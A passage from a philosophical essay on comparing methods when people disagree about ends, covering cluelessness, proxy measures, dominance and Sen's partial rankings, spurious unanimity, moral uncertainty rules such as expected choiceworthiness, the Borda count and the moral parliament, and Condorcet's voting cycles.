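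In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended this reply for some cases. For every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her on the kerb does. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought people could ignore it. She was more worried about complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to expect distant effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets prevent deaths from malaria, which may change the size of the population for generations, and that could make later people better or worse off. Suppose the nets save 100 lives now, and informed people value the later effects at anywhere from a gain of 500 lives to a loss of 500. The total is between +600 and −400, and the evidence doesn't show which end of the range is more likely.

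In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers the plausible rule that a person may choose any option unless another is better under every reasonable set of probabilities. He argues that, if this rule is right, a donor may have no obligation to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Most people will find this hard to believe, and some will take it as a reason to reject the rule.

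Other philosophers have looked for a way to limit how much the distant future matters. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney modelled the chance that later events wipe out the difference an action makes. If that chance is 1% a year, an effect worth one unit a year adds up to about 100 units on average, even if the world lasts forever. Tarsney didn't conclude that people can ignore the distant future, since the stakes may be enormous. But his approach replaces a vague worry about endless consequences with the question of how long particular effects last, which evidence can sometimes help answer.

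*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. A donor could then choose bed nets because of the children they protect. This fits how most people think, but it is not neutral between ends, because someone whose main concern is future generations would be setting aside most of what she cares about.

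A cut-off date has the same drawback, and so does a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year before it arrives. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same benefit today. Economists may have good reasons to discount money, which people can invest. But applying the same rate to lives favours people who care mostly about the present over those who think lives matter equally whenever they occur.

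Cluelessness is a problem for non-consequentialists too, because almost every moral theory gives people some reason to do good. I think the most practical response for someone comparing methods is to look for distant effects that people can study, as the Perry researchers did, and to say which period the comparison covers.

### Measures that stand in for the end

Many ends cannot be measured directly, so evaluators use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the end. A school may use test scores as a proxy for learning, and a police force may use arrests as a proxy for safety. If people understand the end differently, a proxy can be much closer to one side's version than to the other's, even though it looks neutral because everyone can check the figures.

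Suppose Alice and Bob sit on a school board that is choosing a history course. Alice mainly wants pupils to know what happened, and Bob mainly wants them to judge conflicting evidence. The board tries two courses and gives the pupils two tests.

| Course | Facts test | Essay on conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising facts | 80% | 48% |
| Working with sources | 68% | 60% |

If the board uses only the facts test, perhaps because a machine can mark it, Alice's course wins by 12 points. Nobody has cheated, and Bob may accept every mark, but he still loses because the board measured what Alice cares about and called it "learning history".

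Combining the tests doesn't make the measure neutral. If each counts for half, the courses tie at 64%. Giving the facts test more weight puts memorising facts ahead, and giving it less puts working with sources ahead. So whoever sets the weights decides which course comes out ahead, though they may think of this as a detail of marking.

The bias can grow once people act on the measure. Patton quotes the educational researcher Lee Cronbach and his associates, who warned that whatever an evaluator measures tends to become a main goal of the people running the programme. If teachers concentrate on getting pupils through a reading test, some pupils may pass it and still be functionally illiterate. Likewise, if the board keeps using the facts test, the teachers who work with sources will have good reason to spend less time on them. Bob's course might then score better while giving pupils less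 of what he wanted from it.

Sometimes a proxy favours one method because of how that method works. Suppose a city compares extra police patrols with a youth programme, and uses arrests to measure safety. The patrols will produce more arrests even if they prevent no crime, while the youth programme will produce fewer if it succeeds. Surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime would be fairer to the youth programme. But they would still leave out the harm to innocent people whom the police stop and search, and some residents may consider freedom from that harm part of being safe.

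Measuring outcomes in money can favour one side less visibly. Suppose a city can build a park in only one of two districts, and it asks households what they would pay for it. In the poorer district, 1,500 households would pay $20 each, or $30,000 in total. In the richer one, 500 households would pay $100 each, or $50,000. The richer district gets the park, although three times as many households would use it in the poorer one. By comparing total dollars, the city gives each richer household five times the weight of a poorer one, which may have offered $20 only because it couldn't afford more.

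Before the trial begins, the school board could ask Alice and Bob whether each would still accept the measure if it favoured the other's course. This resembles the check for partisan nudge bias, except that it tests the measure instead of the method. If Bob says that a high score on the facts test wouldn't persuade him, he should name a result that would. The board can then collect both results and report them separately.

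## Ranking methods without settling the end

When a school board reports scores on its facts test and its essays separately, it may find that students in one course did worse on both. It can then drop that course without deciding which skill matters more. People who disagree about ends can often reject most of the available methods without resolving their disagreement.

### Four plans and three ends

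Suppose a town council has four plans for its riverbank. Its members want flood protection, wildlife and public access to the water, but they disagree about how much each matters. They do agree on how well each plan would serve each end. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 100.

| Plan | X (flood protection) | Y (wildlife) | Z (public access) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 70 | 50 |
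| R | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| S | 20 | 90 | 30 |

P scores higher than R on all three ends. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every end and better on at least one, so P dominates R. Nobody who wants all three ends has a reason to choose R over P.

The other comparisons depend on weights. A weight is the share of importance that someone gives to an end, and the three weights add up to 1. A plan's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that end. Q beats P by 30 points on wildlife and loses by 10 on each of the others. If wildlife has weight y, flood protection and access share the remaining 1 − y, so Q's lead over P is:

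30y − 10(1 − y) = 40y − 10

Q therefore beats P exactly when wildlife has more than a quarter of the weight. How people divide the rest makes no difference, because P leads by 10 points on both flood protection and access.

S is the best plan for wildlife. It beats Q by 20 points there, but loses by 40 on flood protection and by 20 on access. Even if flood protection has no weight, S beats Q overall only if wildlife has more than half the weight. If access has no weight instead, wildlife must have more than two thirds. A council whose members all give wildlife less than half the weight can drop S.

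That leaves P and Q, and the choice between them depends only on whether wildlife deserves more than a quarter of the weight. Councillors can stop arguing about whether floods matter more than footpaths, because the answer won't affect the choice. If one gives wildlife 30% and another 45%, they already agree on Q. Equal weights aren't neutral here, just as they weren't for the school board's tests, because they give wildlife a third and so favour Q.

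### What the scores assume

Dominance requires very little measurement. The council only needs to know that P is better than R for wildlife, not by how much.

The weighted totals require much stronger assumptions. They treat a point as worth the same anywhere on the scale, so going from 70 to 90 on wildlife counts as much as going from 20 to 40. If fish die out in any river that scores below 50, P and R would both lose the fish, and the totals would not show it. The totals also assume that the value of one end doesn't depend on another, but people may care more about wildlife if they can get to the water to see it.

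The threshold of a quarter also depends on how the wildlife scale is set. Suppose an ecologist decides that a score of 100 should stand for a river twice as rich in wildlife, and halves every wildlife score. Nothing has changed on the river, but Q now leads P by only 15 points on wildlife, and wins only if wildlife gets more than 40% of the weight. The council would do better to ask about the trade itself. If Q would bring back the otters, while P would protect 50 more houses and open another mile of path, each councillor can say which they would rather have without using percentages.

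The scores are forecasts and may be wrong. If P's wildlife score should be 45 instead of 40, the threshold rises from 25% to about 29%. That would change the vote of a councillor who gives wildlife a weight of 27%, but not the vote of one who gives it 40%.

Even dominance assumes that nobody rejects any of the ends. A resident who hates having strangers near her garden may prefer R to P because R would bring fewer of them.

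### Keeping the comparisons that everyone accepts

Amartya Sen's intersection approach turns this reasoning into a procedure. People decide which weightings are admissible, meaning that someone could reasonably hold them, and keep only the comparisons that every admissible weighting supports. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of methods but not others.

Suppose Alice and Bob sit on the riverbank council. Alice gives 60% of the weight to flood protection and 20% to each of the other ends. Bob gives 20% to flood protection and 40% to each of the others.

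| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's total | 62 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| Bob's total | 54 | 60 | 46 | 52 |

They disagree about how to rank P against Q and R against S. They agree on the other four comparisons, because both rank P and Q above R and S. Their disagreement about R and S doesn't matter in practice as long as the town can have P or Q.

The more weightings people admit, the fewer comparisons survive.

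| Admissible weightings | Comparisons that survive | Plans nothing beats |
|---|---|---|
| Any at all | P over R | P, Q, S |
| Any that give wildlife less than half | P over R, Q over S | P, Q |
| Alice's and Bob's | P and Q over R and S | P, Q |
| Any that give wildlife between a quarter and a half | Q over P, R and S; P over R | Q |

If people admit every weighting, they can rank methods only by dominance. To rank more of them, they have to exclude some weightings as unreasonable, and the procedure doesn't determine which. A biologist who cares only about wildlife would choose S. A council that drops S because "nobody reasonable" gives wildlife more than half the weight has overruled her. People can usually agree more easily that a few extreme weightings are unreasonable than that a single one is correct, but those with extreme views will notice that the procedure isn't neutral.

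Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, uses the abolition of slavery to show that people can agree on an improvement without agreeing on what a perfectly just society looks like. Adam Smith would probably have left more to markets in a society without slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft thought ideal, but both could agree that ending slavery would make society better. Sen was arguing against John Rawls, whose theory of justice begins with people unanimously choosing principles for a just society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own interests from them. Sen replied that impartial people might all value both liberty and economic equality and still weigh them differently. Without unanimous agreement, Rawls's theory couldn't get started, but a partial ranking could still guide many decisions.

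Sen's example of slavery makes agreement on a ranking look easier than it was. Slave owners did not share the ranking, and many defended a different one at length. Sen would say that their arguments could not withstand impartial public discussion, and he would surely be right. But then the agreement he describes exists only among people whose reasoning meets some standard, and in an ongoing dispute the parties may disagree about who meets it.

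### Choosing from an unfinished ranking

A partial ranking may not contain a best method. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. If the council can't rank P against Q, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Sen argues that people can reasonably choose any maximal option, and that their reasoning can be complete even if they haven't found an optimal one.

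Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical story who starves between two haystacks. In many versions the haystacks are equally good, but Sen prefers one in which one haystack is better and the donkey can't work out which. Either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey has a good reason to eat from one of them, though no reason to pick one over the other. The council has the same reason to choose P or Q if the alternative is to leave the town without flood defences for another ten years.

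Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, agrees that rationality doesn't require a person to rank every pair of options, but argues for a different rule for choosing among them, which he calls Strong Maximality.

Sen's rule can also go wrong when people apply it to one pair at a time. Suppose the council admits every weighting that gives wildlife less than half, and adopts P. A year later someone proposes Q. The council can't say Q is worse, so it switches. Then someone proposes R. A councillor who cares almost entirely about public access would prefer R to Q, so the council can't say R is worse either, and it switches again. But R is worse than P on all three ends. To avoid this, the council should compare each proposal with every plan it could still adopt, including the ones it has given up.

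### Unknown rankings and incomparable methods

The council's ranking is incomplete because Alice and Bob disagree, although each can rank all four plans. One person's ranking can be incomplete too. Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking hard, Ashraf may be unable to say that either choice is at least as good as the other. He can still say that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria.

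Ashraf might not know which choice is better. Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or more thought could fill it, and assertive if the person has concluded that neither option is at least as good as the other. He adds that whether a person can rank two options has little to do with whether the options have a common unit. Apples and bananas have no common unit, but a person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them.

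The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to recognise incomparable options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he considers someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice. But the higher salary may not make law better, and Raz took this to show that neither career is better and that they aren't equal. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray uses a similar case, in which a person can't rank saving a human life against winning a sum of money, and still can't when the prize is bigger.

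Raz's test shows that a person doesn't regard two options as equal, but it can't show that the options are incomparable, because someone who just doesn't know which is better would respond the same way. If I don't know which of two sealed boxes holds more money, and the difference could be thousands of dollars, I still won't know which to take after you add a dollar to the left one.

The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees with Raz that two options may not be equal even though neither is better, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She asks how Mozart and Michelangelo compare in creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with the bad one and ending with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She thinks a slight improvement can't make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the one before was comparable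 with him, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. She says Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics reply that her argument resembles the one about removing grains from a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. They think "more creative" may just be vague.

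Someone choosing a method most needs to know whether more inquiry would help. If the council can't rank P and Q because nobody knows how many otters would return, it could pay for a survey or try Q on one stretch of river. If its members know exactly what each plan would do and still can't rank them, a survey would waste money. People seldom know which situation they are in, so it is reasonable to look for more evidence while it is cheap, and then choose.

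### Agreeing on the method itself

All these procedures start from a list of ends. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials often do without one. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom 1959) imagines an administrator who has to do something about inflation. In theory he would list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and then compare every possible policy. In practice he aims to keep prices level, considers a few other goals at most, and ignores the rest. Lindblom called the theoretical procedure the root method and the practical one the branch method, or successive limited comparisons.

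In the section *The Test of 'Good' Policy*, Lindblom writes that under the root method a policy is good if it attains a stated objective, so people who can't agree on an objective have no test. Under the branch method, the test is whether people agree on the policy itself. He mentions a suggestion that Congress kept extending old-age insurance because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions. Labour mediators similarly reported that employers and unions could agree on specific proposals but not on the criteria for choosing them.

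Lindblom concluded that an administrator can sensibly defend a policy "without being able to specify what it is good for". In his view, trying to get a colleague to agree on ends as well would achieve nothing and start an unnecessary quarrel. He anticipated the objection that agreement is a poor substitute for checking a policy against its objectives, and replied that objectives themselves have authority only because people agree on them.

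That reply proves less than he needed. Even if objectives rest on agreement, people who share one can discover that a policy fails to achieve it, while two officials who agree only on the policy have no such test. Agreement also depends on who takes part. An employer and a union might agree on a wage rise that customers will pay for. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a summary for students, says that the branch method neglects important outcomes, alternative policies and affected values. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that Lindblom took a strong consensus on values for granted, and that globalisation and "culture wars" have since made this assumption untenable. If so, officials can expect to find fewer policies that everyone supports.

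The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a similar practice among judges. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often agree about a particular case, or a modest principle, without agreeing on a theory that would explain it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because each species helps to keep an ecosystem stable, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought judges should usually settle cases this way, because they have little time and no special talent for philosophy, and because a judge who is outvoted on narrow grounds isn't told that her deepest beliefs are false.

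Sunstein did not regard such agreement as proof that a decision is right. He accepted that people may agree on something unjust and sometimes need a deeper theory to notice. He defended leaving the reasons unstated mainly as a way for people with different beliefs to live together under one legal system. Lindblom, by contrast, called agreement the only practicable test of whether a policy is correct.

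### Agreement that rests on opposite forecasts

The Pareto principle is economists' version of Lindblom's test. It holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, Mongin objected that the principle ignores why people agree. He called it spurious unanimity when people agree on a choice for different reasons.

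His example is a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour across the river. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge if the people want one. They all do, but for different reasons. Some think the bridge will bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to that. The others think it will bring only a little more trade, which will make life easier for the poor and leave the old ways intact.

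Suppose Alice wants the old way of life to disappear and Bob wants to keep it. Leaving the river without a bridge is worth 0 to both.

| | Probability that the bridge sweeps away the old ways | Value if it does | Value if it doesn't | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| Bob | 0.2 | −10 | +10 | +6 |

Alice expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and Bob expects the same because he gives a probability of 0.8 to the opposite result. If they shared a probability p for the result Alice predicts, she would expect 20p − 10 and he would expect 10 − 20p. Each figure is the negative of the other, so at most one of them can expect to gain, and at p = 0.5 neither does. Once the bridge is built, one of them will be 10 better off and the other 10 worse off. Their agreement is like a bet, which two people accept because each expects to win, so it is not evidence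 that both will gain.

Mongin argues that someone deciding for both Alice and Bob needs a reason to build the bridge. He thinks a preference isn't a reason by itself, so the decision-maker has to look at the reasons behind their preferences, and those reasons conflict. The decision-maker may still conclude that the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with Alice or Bob.

This defeats Lindblom's claim that agreement is a test of whether a policy is correct. It weakens Sunstein's position less, because Mongin sets aside the democratic principle that governments should do what citizens unanimously decide. Alice and Bob may be entitled to their bridge even if their vote is no evidence that it will do any good.

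The objection does not affect dominance either. P is better than R for floods, wildlife and access, and the councillors accept the same forecasts, so no councillor's reason for preferring P counts against it for another.

### When different reasons still support a method

Mongin also applies his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group he calls the cynics want the first effect but dislike the second, because comfortable people will demand more political power. The sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both want the bridge, but Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too.

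I find this much less convincing. If the cynics value the two effects at +8 and −3, and the sentimentalists value them at −3 and +8, each group gains 5 by its own standard, and neither will be disappointed. Mongin is right that their agreement doesn't show whether ending the old way of life is good. But if someone wants a method that both groups will still prefer after they see what it does, this bridge meets that condition and the uncertain one doesn't.

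People can check for the difference by exchanging forecasts. If Alice used Bob's probability of 0.2, she would expect to lose 6 from the uncertain bridge, and Bob would expect the same loss if he used hers. Old-age insurance may well pass the same check. The bill could both strengthen welfare programmes and reduce union demands, so a liberal could accept everything the conservative predicted and still vote for it.

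Agreement can be especially good evidence when people share an end but have looked at different facts. Suppose two engineers want to know whether a dam is safe, and beforehand it is as likely to be safe as not. Each uses a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. If both tests find the dam safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 94%, compared with 80% from either test alone, because the engineers are relying on different evidence.

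Even here, a shared opinion can mislead if people haven't pooled their information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and each estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Anyone who draws white puts the chance at 10%, because the other person probably drew black, which would make the number one. Anyone who draws black puts it at 90%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. An observer who adopted their shared estimate would be badly wrong, and the two would realise this themselves if they told each other their estimates.

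The same thing can happen on a panel of judges. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, considers three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages only if he had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused harm by his negligence.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
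| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges would refuse damages, but a majority accepts each of the three conditions that together require damages. Suppose each condition had a 50% chance of holding before the judges voted, and each judge is independently right about each condition 90% of the time. A two-to-one vote for a condition then makes it 90% likely to hold, and the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The defendant therefore probably owes damages, even though every judge would refuse them. If the judges are right only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 34%, and their unanimous refusal is probably correct.

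Nehring argues that unanimity counts for a lot when people are deciding about their own interests, and for little when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. If three friends all prefer the same restaurant for different reasons, they should go there, but a court owes the defendant a decision that follows from the law. Councils fall somewhere in between, because their members partly represent residents' interests and are partly responsible for getting the facts right.

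### Agreement among people who can't give a probability

Alice and Bob each had a single probability for what the bridge would do. Often people can't honestly give one, only a range that seems plausible. Economists call this ambiguity. A common model of it resembles Sen's intersection approach, with probabilities in place of weights. A person ranks one policy at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability she finds plausible.

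Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even when people find the same probabilities plausible. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform, and keeping the present policy is worth 0 to both. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other the values are swapped. Both find any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the state that favours Ann.

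At a probability of 0.8, Ann would gain 10 on average from the reform, so she won't say that the present policy is at least as good. At 0.2, Bob would gain 10, so he won't say it either. But each politician is relying on a probability at which the other would lose 50. Whichever state occurs, one of them gains 30 and the other loses 70, so if their interests count equally, the reform is certain to be worse. This is a reason to doubt the principle, natural as it seems, that society should decline to say the present policy is at least as good if nobody will say so.

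Kurata and Nakamura prove that this extends beyond the example. Suppose people's values differ enough, and whenever every individual declines to rank one policy at least as high as another, society must decline too. Then society can give weight only to the values of people who all share a single exact probability, or only to the values of one person.

Kurata and Nakamura avoid this result by requiring society to follow such shared refusals only where people agree about the value of the outcomes at stake. Suppose both politicians now value the reform at 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state's probability is at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the present policy. Danan and colleagues' earlier rule, from 2016, would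 let society settle on 0.8 and adopt the reform anyway. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, society must keep at least one weighted average of every pair made up of one of Ann's plausible probabilities and one of Bob's. Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3 therefore require it to keep some probability from 0.3 to 0.6, at which the reform does worse than the present policy.

The rule protects doubts that people share about the facts. It requires nothing in the original case, where Ann and Bob want opposite results, so they would still need another way to decide.

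## Deciding when the ranking depends on the disputed end

The riverbank council has dropped R and S, but someone still has to choose between P and Q, and better forecasts won't help. P leads Q by 10 − 40y points, where y is the weight given to wildlife, so P is 2 points ahead if that weight is 20% and 10 points behind if it is 50%.

A mayor who decides alone may be unsure how much wildlife matters. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Members of a council may each be sure how much it matters and still disagree. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* describes these problems as closely related, but notes that they have produced two very different research programmes, one in ethics and one in political philosophy.

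### A mayor in two minds

Suppose the mayor is considering two views. The flood view gives 60% of the weight to flood protection and 20% to wildlife, while the wildlife view gives 30% to flood protection and 50% to wildlife. Both give 20% to public access. She thinks the flood view is 60% likely to be right and the wildlife view 40%.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total on the flood view | 62 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
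| Total on the wildlife view | 53 | 63 | 43.5 | 57 |

The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", tells her to follow the view she finds most likely, so she should choose P. Another rule tells her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a view favours an option. She multiplies P's lead on each view by that view's probability and adds the results:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8

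P ranks below Q, so she should choose Q. Under this rule, she would choose P only if she were more than 83% sure of the flood view.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, provided that the views supply comparable numbers. They argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. A person can sensibly give a moral view a 40% chance of being true even though moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the digit is 7.

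Following the favourite theory can make a choice depend on an irrelevant distinction. Suppose the mayor realises that the flood view comes in two versions, which she finds equally likely and which disagree only about whether the town should light its footpaths. Each now has a probability of 30%, so the wildlife view becomes her favourite and she should switch to Q, even though what she learned has nothing to do with the river. She could avoid this by choosing the plan most likely to be right, which is P however she divides the views.

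That rule still leaves out how much is at stake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who can give a medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. On either view, giving all the medicine to one of them is right, giving it all to the other is extremely wrong, and splitting it is slightly wrong. Splitting the medicine seems the sensible choice, although Susan is certain it is wrong. Both of the rules based only on probabilities would exclude it.

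Paying attention to stakes can go too far, however. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) consider a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. If a new road would kill a million insects, someone with 1% credence in that theory would have to treat the road as seriously as 10,000 human deaths. They call this problem fanaticism.

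### Whether a point means the same on both views

The figure of −2.8 also assumes that a point on the flood view is worth the same as a point on the wildlife view. Some philosophers think such comparisons are meaningless. Each view's unit is arbitrary, just as Alice's and Bob's were when they valued the umbrella. Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that people should just follow the theory they think most likely.

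MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that some comparisons are obvious. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism differ only in whether they count animals. Saving a human life then seems to matter equally on both, which gives them a common unit. This shows that comparison is sometimes possible, but the mayor's case is harder because her wildlife view might give otters more weight than the flood view does, or it might give houses less.

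She can calculate P's expected lead under each interpretation. If flood protection matters equally on both views, she should double all the numbers on the wildlife view, and the lead becomes −6.8. If wildlife matters equally on both, she should multiply the original numbers on the wildlife view by 0.4, and the lead becomes −0.4. Q wins in both cases, and P would win only if a point on the wildlife view were worth less than 0.3 points on the flood view, so she can choose Q without settling the exact rate.

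When people can't compare the theories' units of value at all, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest giving each theory equal influence by dividing its values by their standard deviation, so that every theory's values are equally spread out. Ted Lockhart had proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. The three object that his method gives too much influence to a theory that sorts nearly everything into "permitted" and "forbidden". Under his method, a person with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying couldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if she had 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism.

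For the four plans, the standard deviations are about 10.4 on the flood view and 7.1 on the wildlife view. Dividing by these makes P's lead 0.19 on the flood view and −1.41 on the wildlife view. Its expected lead is −0.45, so Q wins again. But if the mayor listed only P and Q, the method would treat the 2-point gap and the 10-point gap as the same size, and the plan that ranks higher on the more probable view would win. She could avoid this by measuring the spread over every decision she might face, but then she would have to say what those decisions are.

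### Views that give only a ranking

Some moral views rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Kant's ethics, on one plausible reading, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but has no measure of the differences. For such views, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. They weight each view's points by the probability that the view is correct.

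In their example, a judge named Julia is almost sure that a defendant is innocent. An acquittal will start a deadly riot, while a retrial would probably give people time to calm down.

| Julia's credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Julia's favourite theory ranks conviction first, but the other two, which together have 65% of her credence, rank it last. The Borda count gives a retrial 1.34 points, an acquittal 0.96 and a conviction 0.70. These scores reflect her certainty that a retrial is at least second best.

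A drawback of the Borda count is that the order of two plans can depend on whether a third is on the list. With all four of the mayor's plans on the list, Q beats P by 2.4 points to 2.2. If she removes S, P beats Q by 1.6 to 1.4. Neither view would choose S, but the wildlife view ranks it between Q and P, which widens Q's lead over P. Someone who wanted Q could therefore help it by adding a plan that nobody would build.

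Many voting theorists prefer rules that always choose an option if it beats every other option head to head. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject these rules because raising your credence in a moral view can change the chosen option to one that view ranks lower. In their example, a military commander is choosing among four tactics and is unsure which of five moral views is right. New arguments for one view lead her to raise her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. Under a simple rule of this kind, her choice then changes from that view's second-best tactic to its third-best.

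### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) sketched another approach, which he had been developing with Toby Ord. The mayor imagines a parliament with 60 delegates for the flood view and 40 for the wildlife view. They bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide. Newberry and Ord add that the delegates should believe a lottery will choose the plan, with each plan's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the mayor will actually adopt the plan with the most votes. This false belief gives the majority a reason to bargain with the minority.

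If each group votes for its favourite, the flood delegates expect 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 60 = 61.2 points by their own standard, and the wildlife delegates expect 57 by theirs. Suppose a new plan, T, is worth 61.5 on the flood view and 60 on the wildlife view. Both groups prefer T to the lottery, so all 100 delegates could vote for it. If the mayor maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would choose Q over T, because Q averages 61.2 and T averages 60.9.

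Newberry and Ord count this willingness to compromise in the parliament's favour. If one option is worth 10 on one view and 1 on the other, and a second option is worth the reverse, maximising expected choiceworthiness never chooses a compromise worth 5 on both views, because one of the extremes always averages at least 5.5, however credence is divided. But if the units are comparable, the compromise does worse on average, and the mayor needs some reason to accept that. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does choose a compromise that is nearly as good as the best option on each view, as splitting the medicine seems to be.

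The parliament is less helpful when nobody has thought of a plan like T. With only P and Q to vote on, the flood delegates have no reason to give way, and P wins by 60 to 40 even though the wildlife delegates have much more to lose. The wildlife delegates could offer their votes on another matter in exchange for support on this one, so the result depends on how many decisions the parliament considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the proposal is so underspecified that the parliament's behavior is largely indeterminate. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

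### When the doubt is between people

The mayor weights each view by how likely she thinks it is. A view held by 40% of a council's members isn't necessarily 40% likely to be right, and a member who is sure of it will not accept that figure. Councillors, unlike theories, can also complain of unfair treatment. They can lie about their preferences to get a better result, whereas the mayor already knows how each theory ranks the plans.

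Some councillors who disagree may also be unsure which moral view is correct. Kurata and Nakamura designed their 2025 model for uncertainty about facts, but it can also describe this moral uncertainty among people who all want to do what is right. Suppose Alice thinks the probability that the flood view is correct is between 70% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 80% and 95%. If they accept the table's units, P is better than Q only when that probability is above 83%, so neither can say that P is at least as good as Q. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, the council must consider every probability that both find plausible, from 80% to 90%, so it can't rank P above Q either. The rule stops a chair from justifying P by picking a convenient figure from the shared range, such as 90%, but it leaves the council without a plan.

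### Voting

Majority voting is simple with two plans. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that with three, a majority can prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. Suppose the town can afford only one riverside project, and three equally large groups rank three plans.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
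| Riverside households | Wall | Wetland | Promenade |
| Birdwatchers | Wetland | Promenade | Wall |
| Café owners | Promenade | Wall | Wetland |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the wall to the wetland, two thirds prefer the wetland to the promenade, and two thirds prefer the promenade to the wall. Whichever project the town chooses, most voters would rather have another one. A chair can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If she starts with the wall against the wetland, the wall wins and then loses to the promenade. If she starts with the wetland against the promenade, the wetland wins and then loses to the wall. A person who finds three views equally likely can get the same cycle in her own moral parliament.

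The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group with a finite number of members wants a rule that turns their rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It might reasonably ask that the rule should:

- work whatever rankings people have;
- put one option above another if everyone does;
- rank any two options by looking only at how people rank those two;
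- produce a complete ranking that never goes round in circles;
- give nobody the power to impose every one of his preferences on the group.

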